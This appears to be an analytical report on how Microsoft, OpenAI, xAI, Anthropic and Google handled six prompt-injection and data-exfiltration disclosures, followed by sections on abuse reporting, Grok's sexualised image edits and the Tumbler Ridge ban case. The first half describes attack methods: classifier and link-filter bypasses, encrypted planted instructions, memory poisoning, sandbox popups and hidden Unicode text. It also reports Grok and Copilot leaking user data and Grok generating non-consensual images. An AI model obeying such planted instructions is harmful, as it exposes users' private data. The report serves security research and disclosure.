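Vendors publish timetables for how they intend to handle reports. Six disclosures from 2025 and 2026 have enough public dates to trace how vendors handled them in practice. Microsoft and OpenAI fixed three of the flaws. Anthropic rejected a report and then accepted it, Google declined to act on another, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was still leaking data eleven weeks after xAI learned of the problem.

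### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, told Microsoft about EchoLeak, the flaw that let an outsider steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. The patch therefore came 90 to 150 days after Aim's report.

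Microsoft confirmed the flaw and listed it as CVE-2025-32711. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports a severity of Critical and a score of 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and thanked Aim for reporting it privately.

Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft said no attackers had reached users' data. Outsiders cannot check this because Microsoft holds the records. Microsoft's statement is still stronger evidence than a researcher's remark that no attacks have come to light, because Microsoft could check those records.

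EchoLeak combined several bypasses. The case study *EchoLeak* describes how the attacker's email got past the classifier that Microsoft uses to detect injections, and how the attack then got around the software that removes links from Copilot's replies. A vendor can stop an attack like this by blocking any one of the bypasses, which helps protect customers quickly. But the others may still work, and someone who finds a replacement for the blocked one has a new attack.

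Researchers found more attacks on the same product. Johann Rehberger reported further flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot and the consumer version during 2025. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red, says that Microsoft has since patched them under a single entry, CVE-2026-24299. In 2026 the security company Varonis found another attack, which it named SearchLeak, that takes data out of the enterprise product. These findings fit the view that closing one route for data to leave makes the model no harder to mislead, but they don't mean that the EchoLeak repair failed.

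Aim described EchoLeak as the first known zero-click AI vulnerability. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions can be right. Many of the earlier attacks needed the victim to click a link, and removing the click moves a flaw from Important to Critical on Microsoft's scale. But a developer who had read about any of those attacks would have known what to look for.

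### CoSnitch in the consumer Copilot

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three flaws in Microsoft's Copilot that an attacker could combine. A link could open Copilot and run the attacker's prompt as soon as the victim clicked it. The prompt could then collect data from connected services, such as Gmail or Google Drive, and send it out in the address of a web page that Copilot fetched. Separately, a planted web page could write an attacker's instructions into Copilot's memory when the user asked for a summary. Varonis reported the flaws to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft patched them on 18 August 2026.

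In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password in plain text. Gmail worked correctly, because the user had given Copilot permission to read the mailbox. The weak point was the assumption that any prompt in the user's session came from the user.

The researchers found the first flaw by asking Copilot whether a link could run a prompt automatically. Copilot replied that it couldn't, and they kept asking why. Its explanations named an undocumented link setting and the protections that supposedly disabled it. When the researchers tried the setting, it worked. Varonis calls this "meta-hacking" and presents it as a shift in how people find flaws. But a chatbot's account of its own workings is often made up, so the useful evidence came from the test. The source of Copilot's information about the setting remains unclear.

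TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-24301 and gives its score as 8.8, just below the 9.0 at which CVSS ratings become critical. Microsoft hasn't explained how it fixed the flaw. TechRadar guesses that Microsoft told Copilot to stop explaining its safeguards, but that would have been a poor fix on its own because the link would still have worked for anyone who already knew the setting. Disabling automatic prompts would protect users regardless of what Copilot revealed.

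Microsoft made the change on its servers, so users don't need to install the patch. But anyone attacked before 18 August could still have planted instructions in Copilot's memory, because blocking new instructions doesn't remove old ones. According to Varonis, saved instructions survive a password change and stay there until the user deletes them. TechRadar also says that users need to do nothing, but this may not be true for people attacked before the change, unless Microsoft also deleted the planted instructions.

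Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had used CoSnitch in a real attack, but a successful attack could easily have gone unnoticed. According to Varonis's report, the theft looks like an ordinary page request, and the change to memory leaves no log entry that security tools would flag.

The report opens with a warning about data theft "from enterprises", but the flaw was in Copilot Personal, the consumer product. United Nations University clearly distinguishes it from the enterprise version, which it notes has had separate problems. An employee who connects a work account to Copilot Personal could still expose company data, but that involves fewer victims than the opening suggests.

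Microsoft took eight months to patch the CoSnitch flaws, which is long by the usual standards of disclosure. If Varonis had followed Project Zero's 90-day rule, it would have published by the end of March 2026 at the latest, more than four months before the patch. Users could then have disconnected their mail from Copilot, but attackers would have had a working method against everyone who didn't. Varonis chose to wait, and it doesn't explain in its report why the patch took so long. CoSnitch required a click, so Microsoft may have given it lower priority than EchoLeak, or three flaws may have taken longer to repair than one.

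### The Lockdown Mode bypass

Check Point, an Israeli security company, found a way around Lockdown Mode, the ChatGPT setting that restricts outbound requests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the setting limits or turns off features including live web access, images in replies, connectors and file downloads.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode left on a preview that displays web pages written in a conversation. The preview ran inside a sandbox meant to keep the page away from the user's data and stop it from contacting outside servers without permission. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that a page in the preview could still open a popup window without these restrictions, and data could leave through it.

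The most serious version affected an older ChatGPT desktop app, where the popup opened without a click. *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026) describes how a malicious custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that someone has configured and shared) could send the whole conversation to the GPT's creator while the user was chatting. Attackers could also have shown a fake update notice or login page in a window that looked like part of ChatGPT.

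The custom GPT doesn't fit the usual division between direct and indirect injection. Its author writes the instructions that the model is supposed to follow, and so doesn't need to trick the model with a hidden passage in an email. Training models to ignore strangers' instructions would not have helped here. Only the limits on what the page could contact could have kept the author from obtaining the conversation, and those limits had a gap.

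On 18 September, OpenAI told Check Point that it had removed the two permissions that let popups open and leave the sandbox. Check Point retested the technique and found that it no longer worked. This is much stronger evidence of a repair than a failed retest of a prompt injection would be, because a browser permission is either present or absent, while an injection that fails once may succeed on the next try.

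Check Point published its findings on 5 November, 48 days after the fix. Neither The Hacker News nor Duggan, who runs a small threat-intelligence company, gives the date of the original report, so the repair time is unknown. Duggan found no CVE entry. He says that Check Point describes no real attacks, but that nobody has established whether any took place before September.

A week earlier, another company, Parameter Labs, had described a different flaw in the same preview. Someone who opened a shared ChatGPT link and clicked the preview once could lose control of their account. Rehberger also lists an HTML preview among the ways to get data out of Microsoft's Copilot. Two vendors have had trouble with previews, which suggests that developers of other assistants should check theirs.

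Check Point had reported a data leak in ChatGPT before. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), published on 30 March, showed that data could leave the supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its own staff had already identified the problem and that a full fix was in place on 20 February. Vendors find many flaws themselves, but an outside finder usually can't check a vendor's claim to have found a flaw first.

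Both leaks support the earlier warning that an enclosure's software has to control every route out. OpenAI's fixed rules were a sound way to limit the damage from injection, and the repaired mode should still be safer than ChatGPT's default settings. But each new feature can create another route, and the people who write the rules have to know about it.

### The Grok chat-history leak

Adversa AI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, reported a data leak in Grok in June 2026. A user only had to ask Grok to summarise a web page that an attacker had prepared. Grok could then send the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and current chat history to the attacker's server.

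The planted instructions were encrypted, and the page included the key. A filter that only reads the page as text can't decode the instructions, but Grok could decrypt them with its code-running tool. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) argues that the model then trusted the decrypted text more than it would have trusted the page, because the text appeared as the output of its own code. This agrees with Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's finding that models are poor at tracking where text came from.

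*Grok Can Leak Your Chat History to a Web Page* (2026), an unsigned blog post from The AI Downside based on Adversa's findings, says Adversa reported the leak to xAI and HackerOne on 3 June. Adversa followed up in August and could still reproduce the leak on 19 August. It published its findings the next day without the working prompts. By its account, xAI had issued no patch, CVE entry or public advisory.

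Adversa went public after 78 days, slightly sooner than the 90 that Project Zero allows. Waiting another 12 days would have done it little harm and made its conduct harder to criticise. But users had no warning until it published. Adversa also withheld the prompts, which gave users some protection from imitators, though a capable attacker could learn a lot from the description.

The attack succeeded in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts, though with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. At a rate near 40%, five tries in a row would all fail only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), so a triager who followed Adversa's instructions should have been able to see the problem within minutes. Difficulty reproducing the attack would therefore not explain the delay. At OpenAI, the same attack would probably have missed the 50% threshold for a reward.

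The leak requires more action from the victim than EchoLeak did, although Adversa calls it zero-click. EchoLeak used an email, which arrives whether or not the mailbox's owner wants it, and which Copilot may retrieve during an unrelated request. The Grok leak occurs only if someone visits a web page and asks Grok about it. The attacker can improve the odds by choosing a page that people are likely to want summarised.

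The same method had a different effect on Google's Gemini, letting users obtain content that Gemini normally refuses to produce. Adversa's success rate against Gemini fell sharply between June and August, although the method still worked sometimes. Google doesn't pay for reports of jailbreaks, yet Gemini became more resistant while a data-theft flaw in Grok remained unfixed. Google may have been responding to Adversa, or a routine model update may have helped by accident.

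xAI would not have to solve prompt injection to stop the theft. Adversa recommends that software check any action whose details come from a fetched page or from decrypted text. Under such a rule Grok could still read the instructions and even believe them, but it couldn't send the chat history to an address that the page had supplied. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) relays a report by the technology site Ars Technica that Grok was still leaking data when it went to press, around 20 August.

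### The Claude report that Anthropic rejected and then accepted

Rehberger's dispute with Anthropic lasted five days. *Claude Pirate*, another post on his blog Embrace The Red, dates the report to 25 October 2025. Claude had recently become able to access the internet from its code execution tool. The default setting was meant for downloading software packages, but a planted document could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account, as in the Claude Cowork flaw described earlier. In Rehberger's demonstration, Claude uploaded a past conversation. Each upload could be up to 30 megabytes.

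Anthropic closed the report an hour later. The reply on HackerOne said the issue was explicitly out of scope, and a further explanation classed it as a model safety issue. Rehberger publicly disagreed and distinguished safety from security: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries."

On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that data theft of this kind was in scope and that it should not have closed the report. It blamed a "process hiccup". SecurityWeek reports that this message came after Rehberger had published the attack. The publicity probably prompted Anthropic to look again, but Anthropic was also correcting a mistake by its own standards, because it had accepted a very similar report from Rehberger five months earlier.

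That report concerned the leak through *ping* commands in Claude Code. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* says that Rehberger reported it on 26 May 2025. Anthropic quickly rated the flaw High, with a score of 7.1, and had a fix out by 6 June, 11 days after the report. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-55284. In both cases, an outsider's text could make Claude send private data through a channel the developers had approved, and Rehberger proposed a small change to what was allowed.

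One difference is that Anthropic had already warned in its documentation about the risk from Claude's internet access, and had advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. A triager could have taken this to mean that the company knew about the problem and had accepted it. Such a warning is a weak substitute for a fix, because users would have to notice the theft as it happened, and many who saw a setting that allowed only software downloads would have assumed it was safe.

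The attack was also unreliable at first, working on Rehberger's first try and then failing for some time until a different version of the planted text worked. Anthropic closed the report as out of scope within an hour, so difficulty reproducing the attack was probably not the reason, although a triager who had tested only the early version might have concluded that Claude was resisting it.

Anthropic accepted the report but did not close the route in all its products. Rehberger had suggested that the tool should contact only the account of the person using it. On 14 January 2026, 81 days after the report, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) described the Cowork flaw, which the security company PromptArmor had found and which used the same upload service. Cowork is a separate product, so Anthropic may have repaired the original tool by then, but it had still released or kept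 a second product with a weakness that Rehberger had already explained in detail.

### Hidden characters in Gemini

On 18 September 2025, the security company FireTail reported to Google that hidden text could alter Gemini's answers. The text used Unicode characters that are invisible on screen but that a language model can read. FireTail's researcher Viktor Markopoulos put such text in a calendar invitation, and Gemini gave the user different information from what the calendar showed.

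*ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, which Markopoulos published under the name vict0ni, describes an event that appears in the calendar as "Meeting" but contains hidden text that makes Gemini read out an extra sentence saying it is optional. The hidden text could also replace the description, the meeting link and the organiser's details. One test named Barack Obama as the organiser. The victim didn't have to accept the invitation, because Gemini read the event as soon as it arrived.

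Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* reports that Google answered with "no action" and that FireTail then published its findings. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reasoning that the attack "can only result in social engineering". Social engineering means deceiving a person instead of breaking into a system. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that this view places responsibility on the user.

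Google has a reasonable point. Anyone can already send an invitation with a false description or a malicious link, and FireTail didn't take any data in its demonstration. The victim still had to believe the assistant's output and act on it.

Google's argument is weaker where the hidden text makes Gemini misstate facts that the calendar displays correctly. Anyone can write "from the finance director" in an invitation, but the calendar still shows the sender's address. With the hidden text, Gemini names a false organiser while seeming to read from the calendar, so even a cautious user who asks it who sent the invitation gets the attacker's answer. Google also accepts elsewhere that deception can be a product flaw, since the AI reward programme it announced the following month pays for reports of convincing phishing pages on Google's own sites.

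The flaw also looks fairly easy to fix. FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the hidden characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, did not. A vendor that deleted all of these characters would lose a little, because a few emoji, including the flags of Scotland and Wales, use them legitimately. FireTail has an interest in presenting the flaw as serious, because it built its own product for detecting hidden characters, but its comparison with three rival assistants is harder to dismiss for that reason.

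Microsoft fixed a flaw in Copilot that used hidden characters in the same way, according to an August 2024 report cited in Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*. An attacker could use that flaw to steal data. FireTail showed only that the characters could mislead a user, which vendors' rules treat as much less serious.

### Which reports led to repairs

| Case | Reported | Vendor's response | Time to repair | Known attacks |
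|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft) | January 2025 | Confirmed, scored 9.3, CVE | 3 to 5 months | None, according to Microsoft |
| CoSnitch (Microsoft) | December 2025 | Confirmed, scored 8.8, CVE | About 8 months | None seen by Varonis |
| Lockdown Mode bypass (OpenAI) | Date not given | Fixed on 18 September 2026, no CVE | Unknown | None reported |
| Grok leak (xAI) | 3 June 2026 | No patch or advisory by late August | Still open after 77 days | None reported |
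| Claude file theft (Anthropic) | 25 October 2025 | Closed in an hour, accepted in 5 days | Unclear; same route open in Cowork 81 days later | None reported |
| Hidden characters (Google) | 18 September 2025 | No action | Declined | None reported |

Five of the six reports showed private data reaching an outsider, and Google turned down the only one that didn't. This is what one would expect from the vendors' written rules. The two cases involving hidden characters show the pattern more directly, because they used similar techniques but had different consequences. The practical lesson for researchers is to look for a way to demonstrate a leak before reporting a misleading answer.

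Demonstrating a leak did not guarantee a repair. Adversa demonstrated one in Grok that was still unrepaired after eleven weeks, and Rehberger demonstrated one in Claude but the report was rejected. The difficulty of the repairs doesn't explain these outcomes well, because blocking an upload to a stranger's account or a request to an address found in a fetched page is ordinary software work, like removing the popup permissions in ChatGPT.

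A vendor's habits may affect the outcome of a report as much as the flaw does. Microsoft appears twice in the table, and both times it confirmed the problem, assigned a CVE and issued a fix, though slowly. Every other company appears only once, which is too little evidence to separate the effect of the vendor from that of the flaw. Rehberger's two Claude reports show why one result is a weak guide to how a vendor behaves, since the same company fixed one leak in 11 days but dismissed his report of another in an hour.

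CVE entries are a poor guide to what vendors have repaired. Microsoft assigned them to flaws in Copilot even though customers had nothing to install, which counts against techUK's argument that the CVE process only suits static code. Yet the Lockdown Mode bypass in ChatGPT, which could expose whole conversations, appears to have no entry. Copilot's higher CVE count doesn't show that it had more flaws than ChatGPT, since the difference could be due entirely to how the two companies keep records.

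Publicity helped with one of the two rejected reports. Anthropic changed its answer within days, but Google kept its position even after the press covered FireTail's findings. Anthropic's triager seems to have misapplied the company's own standard, whereas Google was defending its standard. News coverage is more likely to correct a mistake in applying a standard than to change the standard itself.

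All six cases are public because someone chose to write about them, and researchers write about striking flaws and annoying refusals. Minor flaws that a vendor fixed in a week are the least likely to appear. Suppose a vendor receives 100 valid reports, repairs 90 and rejects 10. If researchers publish 10% of the repaired cases and 60% of the rejected ones, the public sees nine repairs and six rejections. The vendor then appears to reject 40% of valid reports, when it actually rejects 10%.

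Five of the six reports also come from companies that sell security products or testing. Rehberger published the sixth on a personal blog. The companies' commercial interest affects how they present their findings, as in the warning to enterprises about a consumer product, but it doesn't make the findings false. Vendors confirmed four of the six. The Grok leak deserves somewhat more caution than those four, because the success rate comes from Adversa's own small set of attempts.

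The vendors have said very little about their side of these cases. Google gave a reason for its decision, so others can dispute it. Anthropic called its error a hiccup but did not say whether a person, a written rule or an automated filter caused it, and each would need a different fix. Microsoft has not explained why one Copilot repair took about twice as long as the other.

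## How users' reports of abuse are handled

Vendors' security teams mostly treat obscene chatbot replies and fake nude pictures as content issues. A user who gets such a reply, or who finds a fake nude of herself online, has no exploit to demonstrate and can't claim a bounty. The security teams leave these reports to trust and safety staff, who deal with accounts and content more than with code.

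### From the button to a reviewer

Users usually report abuse by clicking a button next to the chatbot's reply. The user picks a reason and perhaps adds a comment, and the software attaches the model version and other context. Staff often need the conversation as well as the reply. If a chatbot wrote something cruel, for example, they have to check whether the user asked for it, perhaps as dialogue for a play. Sharing the conversation reduces the user's privacy, because someone who flags one bad answer about a divorce may also be sending the vendor everything said before it.

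A person shown in a fake AI-generated picture can't use the report button in the conversation that produced it. She never saw the conversation and may not have an account, so she needs a public web form. She has two reports to make, one to the website that shows the picture and one to the company whose tool made it. The website can remove the picture without knowing how it was made. The company can act against the account, but first it has to connect the picture to a conversation, for example by comparing it with stored outputs or finding a watermark. Both methods may fail if the picture is a cropped screenshot.

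| Vendor | Where content reports go | Totals published for AI features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Report option in ChatGPT, public web form | Child-safety reports |
| Google | Feedback function in each product | Child-safety reports for the whole company, with no AI share |
| Microsoft | The product's own function, the security response centre for listed kinds of content, a separate form for child abuse material | Apparently none for Copilot |
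| Anthropic | Feedback buttons in Claude, email for safety problems | Bans, appeals, reversals, child-safety reports |
| xAI | For Grok's posts on X, the social network's own reporting tools | Apparently none for Grok |

xAI's channel was the weakest when people most needed it. Gizmodo's *Here's When Elon Musk Will Finally Have to Reckon* found that, before a US law required one in May 2026, neither X nor xAI had a formal system for takedown requests from the public. An ordinary user could apparently only report a post for breaking X's rules.

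Software usually sorts cases before a person reads them. Known images of child abuse are the easiest to sort, because a program can compare a file's hash (a short digital fingerprint) with a list of hashes from earlier cases. New images need a classifier. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes using both hash matching and classifiers on files that users upload. OpenAI also bans people who try to get the model to write sexual stories about children, but it reports them to the authorities only if they appear to have uploaded real abuse material.

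A reviewer who confirms a problem has several options and may need to combine them. Removing a picture doesn't remove copies on other sites. A warning may be enough for someone who didn't know the rules. A ban closes an account, but its owner can open another. Changing the model or a classifier protects future targets but doesn't remove pictures that already exist. In the worst cases the vendor can go to the police. US law requires companies that know of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to police.

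### Bans, appeals and child-safety reports

Anthropic publishes the most complete figures. It reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous half-year (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). Appeal figures for the earlier period come from No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign site for banned users that repeats Anthropic's data.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
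|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold in six months, and the company gives no reason. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gave 690,000 bans for the first half of that year but mentioned only breaches of the usage policy, so that figure may cover fewer kinds of ban than the later total. The later total includes accounts opened from unsupported countries and other breaches of Anthropic's terms, so it isn't a count of people who asked for something harmful. A reseller network like the one that ran 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once could add a lot to it. Outsiders also can't tell how many bans began with a user's report.

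The reversals are more worrying than the bans. At least tens of thousands of people lost their accounts and then persuaded Anthropic to give them back. Applying the same success rate to every banned user gives about 1.2 million reversals, which is almost certainly too high because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and those who run accounts in bulk can open new ones instead. The success rate tripled, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became more willing to admit them.

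Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* tells users who want to appeal a ban to log in with the banned account to reach the form. Someone who was banned because a thief took over their account and misused it may be unable to log in, and so unable to appeal. Users banned for breaking the usage policy can still log in to export their data.

Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 (84%) came from hash matches and 2,018 from a classifier that detects new material. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or an immediate risk to a child. These three categories do not account for the remaining 254 reports.

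OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the same six months, up 69% from 75,027 a year earlier. In the first half of 2024 there were 947, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. These counts are a poor measure of the number of offenders. OpenAI explains that it may file several reports about one user or image, and that it counts supplementary reports too. The growth could also come from more users, more features that accept images, or better detection. OpenAI's total is eight times Anthropic's, but ChatGPT also has far more users, so the totals don't show how dangerous one company's products are relative to the other's.

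OpenAI's page has no totals for bans, appeals or referrals to police. Google publishes how many reports it sends to NCMEC but not how many involve AI, so readers can't tell how many relate to Gemini rather than Google's other services.

### Grok's edited photographs

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could reply to a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them, and Grok would post the result publicly. Users did not have to trick Grok, so most of this was misuse rather than a jailbreak. TechYes reports a *New York Times* count of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

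No reporting system could have kept up with 200,000 images a day, so the remedy had to be a change to the feature. Spending one minute on each image would have required more than 400 people working eight-hour shifts every day. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* quotes an apology that Grok's account posted on 28 December for a sexualised image of two young girls. The post included a claim that xAI was reviewing the matter, but a user had prompted Grok to write it, so it is not evidence that anyone at xAI had read a complaint. xAI sent the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies" when Reuters wrote to the company.

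Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account could no longer edit pictures of real people in revealing clothing, and that it would block such images in places where they are illegal. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* adds that X restricted the account's image tools to paying subscribers. The Star's *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) reports that Reuters could still get sexualised images from the chatbot in private until 14 January. A day later, the chatbot seemed to have stopped producing them, at least in some countries.

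xAI didn't name the places where its block applied. A block of this kind also depends on where the user is, so a woman in London would get no protection from someone typing in a country without such a law. The limit to subscribers makes offenders easier to identify, because they have to pay, but it doesn't prevent the first image.

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok. The UK, France, Italy and the European Commission opened inquiries, and Radzat-Lockwood (2026) describes an open letter to xAI from 35 US state attorneys general. xAI changed the product within about three weeks of the apology, but it is hard to say which of these actions prompted the change because they came at about the same time.

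The formal cases have moved much more slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, with no finding. By then, Ofcom had narrowed it to illegal content, after X closed a gap that let some accounts without age checks see pornography. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In May, X promised Ofcom that it would handle user reports faster, including by reviewing 85% of flagged material within 48 hours, but News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026) describes that promise as covering only terrorist and hate content.

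The Commission's case depends partly on whether X assessed the risk beforehand. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to do so every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had to include it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could avoid assessing a risky feature by treating it as a separate product.

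### The 48-hour rule and its limits

The US Take It Down Act lets a person shown in an intimate picture, whether a real photograph or an AI forgery, demand its removal. Since 19 May 2026, covered platforms have had 48 hours after a valid request to remove the picture and any identical copies they know of, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). The FTC takes complaints on a dedicated website and can seek $53,088 per violation.

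A valid request must identify the image, help the platform find it, state in good faith that the person shown didn't consent, and include a signature and contact details. The FTC suggests numbering each request so that the requester can track it. It also urges platforms to accept requests from people without accounts (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *FTC's TAKE IT DOWN Act Stakeholder Letter Signals a New Compliance Priority*, 2026). This matters because the person in the image may never have used the platform.

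The Take It Down Act applies more clearly to sites that host pictures than to tools that generate them. X is clearly a forum for its users' content, but a private image generator shows its output to one person, and lawyers don't agree on whether it is covered. The definition also has a second part. Skadden's *'Take It Down Act' Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images* (2025) summarises this part as covering services "primarily designed" to publish non-consensual intimate images, while Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), another law firm, describes services that regularly publish them or make them available. A general-purpose image generator would not fit Skadden's description but might fit Troutman Pepper Locke's. Traverse Legal's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained* advises any AI platform that can generate or host such images to set up a removal process, which is the safer course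 for the company.

Even where the Act applies, victims have to report each new picture separately. If a user asks the tool for the same thing again, the result will differ slightly, so it isn't an identical copy of the picture already reported. Many of Grok's pictures may also fall outside the Act. Lawyers and congressional staff told CyberScoop that it clearly covers nudes, but that a picture of someone in a bikini may not count as an "intimate visual depiction".

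Critics worry that platforms will remove too much. Suppose, for illustration, that wrongly removing a lawful picture costs a platform $50 in lost goodwill, and that wrongly keeping an unlawful one always costs it $53,088. It would then pay the platform to remove any picture with more than a 0.1% chance of being unlawful (50 / 53,138). If the FTC penalised only one failure in a hundred, the threshold would be about 9%, which still favours removal in most doubtful cases. People can exploit this to suppress embarrassing but lawful pictures. The law firm ZwillGen adds that platforms have little guidance on ambiguous requests and very little time.

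In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let anyone report illegal content. The service must decide on a report without undue delay and give reasons when it restricts a user's content. On larger online platforms, both the person who posted the content and the person who reported it can contest the decision. Wrongly accused users therefore have more protection than under the American rule, but victims have less certainty about when a picture will be removed because the Act sets no general 48-hour limit.

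The EU's Digital Services Act was written for services that store what their users supply. A chatbot's replies come from the model, so it is unclear how far the Act covers them. Vendors apply it feature by feature. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers certain features of Claude.ai, and OpenAI likewise limits its report to listed services. The UK's law has a similar gap. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, it applies to a chatbot only if users can interact with one another, or if the service offers search or produces pornography. A private assistant may therefore fall outside the law.

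Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that companies sell for making child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the ban also covers systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives abuse detection as one example of a safeguard. The ban therefore covers private image generators, which a removal law may miss. But NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported a day after the ban began that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU. One day is too short to judge any law, but Vergnolle reasonably asks why the EU needs new rules before it has enforced the old ones.

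### The Tumbler Ridge account

The Grok images were public, so thousands of people could report them. In a private conversation with a chatbot, there may be no one to report abuse, which leaves the vendor's own monitoring as the only way to notice a threat.

On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had flagged the account and that staff had then reviewed it to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. According to the letter, they banned the account but didn't tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) says that about a dozen employees looked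 at her posts.

The Tumbler Ridge shooter got around her ChatGPT ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the company found the account only after police had released her name. A ban without a referral to police may be enough for a spammer, but when a user might attack people, it removes one tool and also stops the vendor from seeing what that person is thinking.

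OpenAI has since loosened its threshold for referring cases. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before staff can refer the case, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones. O'Leary says OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under the new criteria. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

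O'Leary says in the letter that OpenAI began working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", which would be before the attack. She doesn't mention reviewing accounts that staff had banned under the old criteria. A review might have led to a referral in time, depending on exactly when the criteria changed.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in a US federal court in September. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that the province claims reviewers recommended telling the police and company leaders overruled them. No court has tested this claim. If it is true, the failure lay more in who made the final decision than in detection or review, and a looser written threshold for telling the police wouldn't necessarily fix it. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and families, arguing that they belong in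 British Columbia because they also involve local police, mental health care and gun regulation.

The province says that one telephone call could have prevented the attack. It might have, if police had acted on it in June and the effect had lasted until February. OpenAI has refused to give the province the conversations, so outsiders can't judge how alarming they were.

Governments have few rules for such cases. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the police promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, but it is unclear whether this covers private chats, for the reasons above. Van Dort sees a gap in the law on reporting serious threats. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, criticises OpenAI's promises for being voluntary and says the company hasn't provided a plan for meeting them.

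### Missed harm, wrongful bans and privacy

Asking what would have caught the Tumbler Ridge attacker is a poor way to set the threshold for referring users to the police, because that case is famous for how it ended. Suppose OpenAI banned 2,000 accounts in 2025 for conversations about as alarming as hers, and one of the owners went on to kill people. Reporting all of them would have given the police the killer's name and 1,999 others, including those of novelists, people with intrusive thoughts and teenagers trying to shock a chatbot. OpenAI knows how many such accounts it actually banned and could publish the number without identifying anyone.

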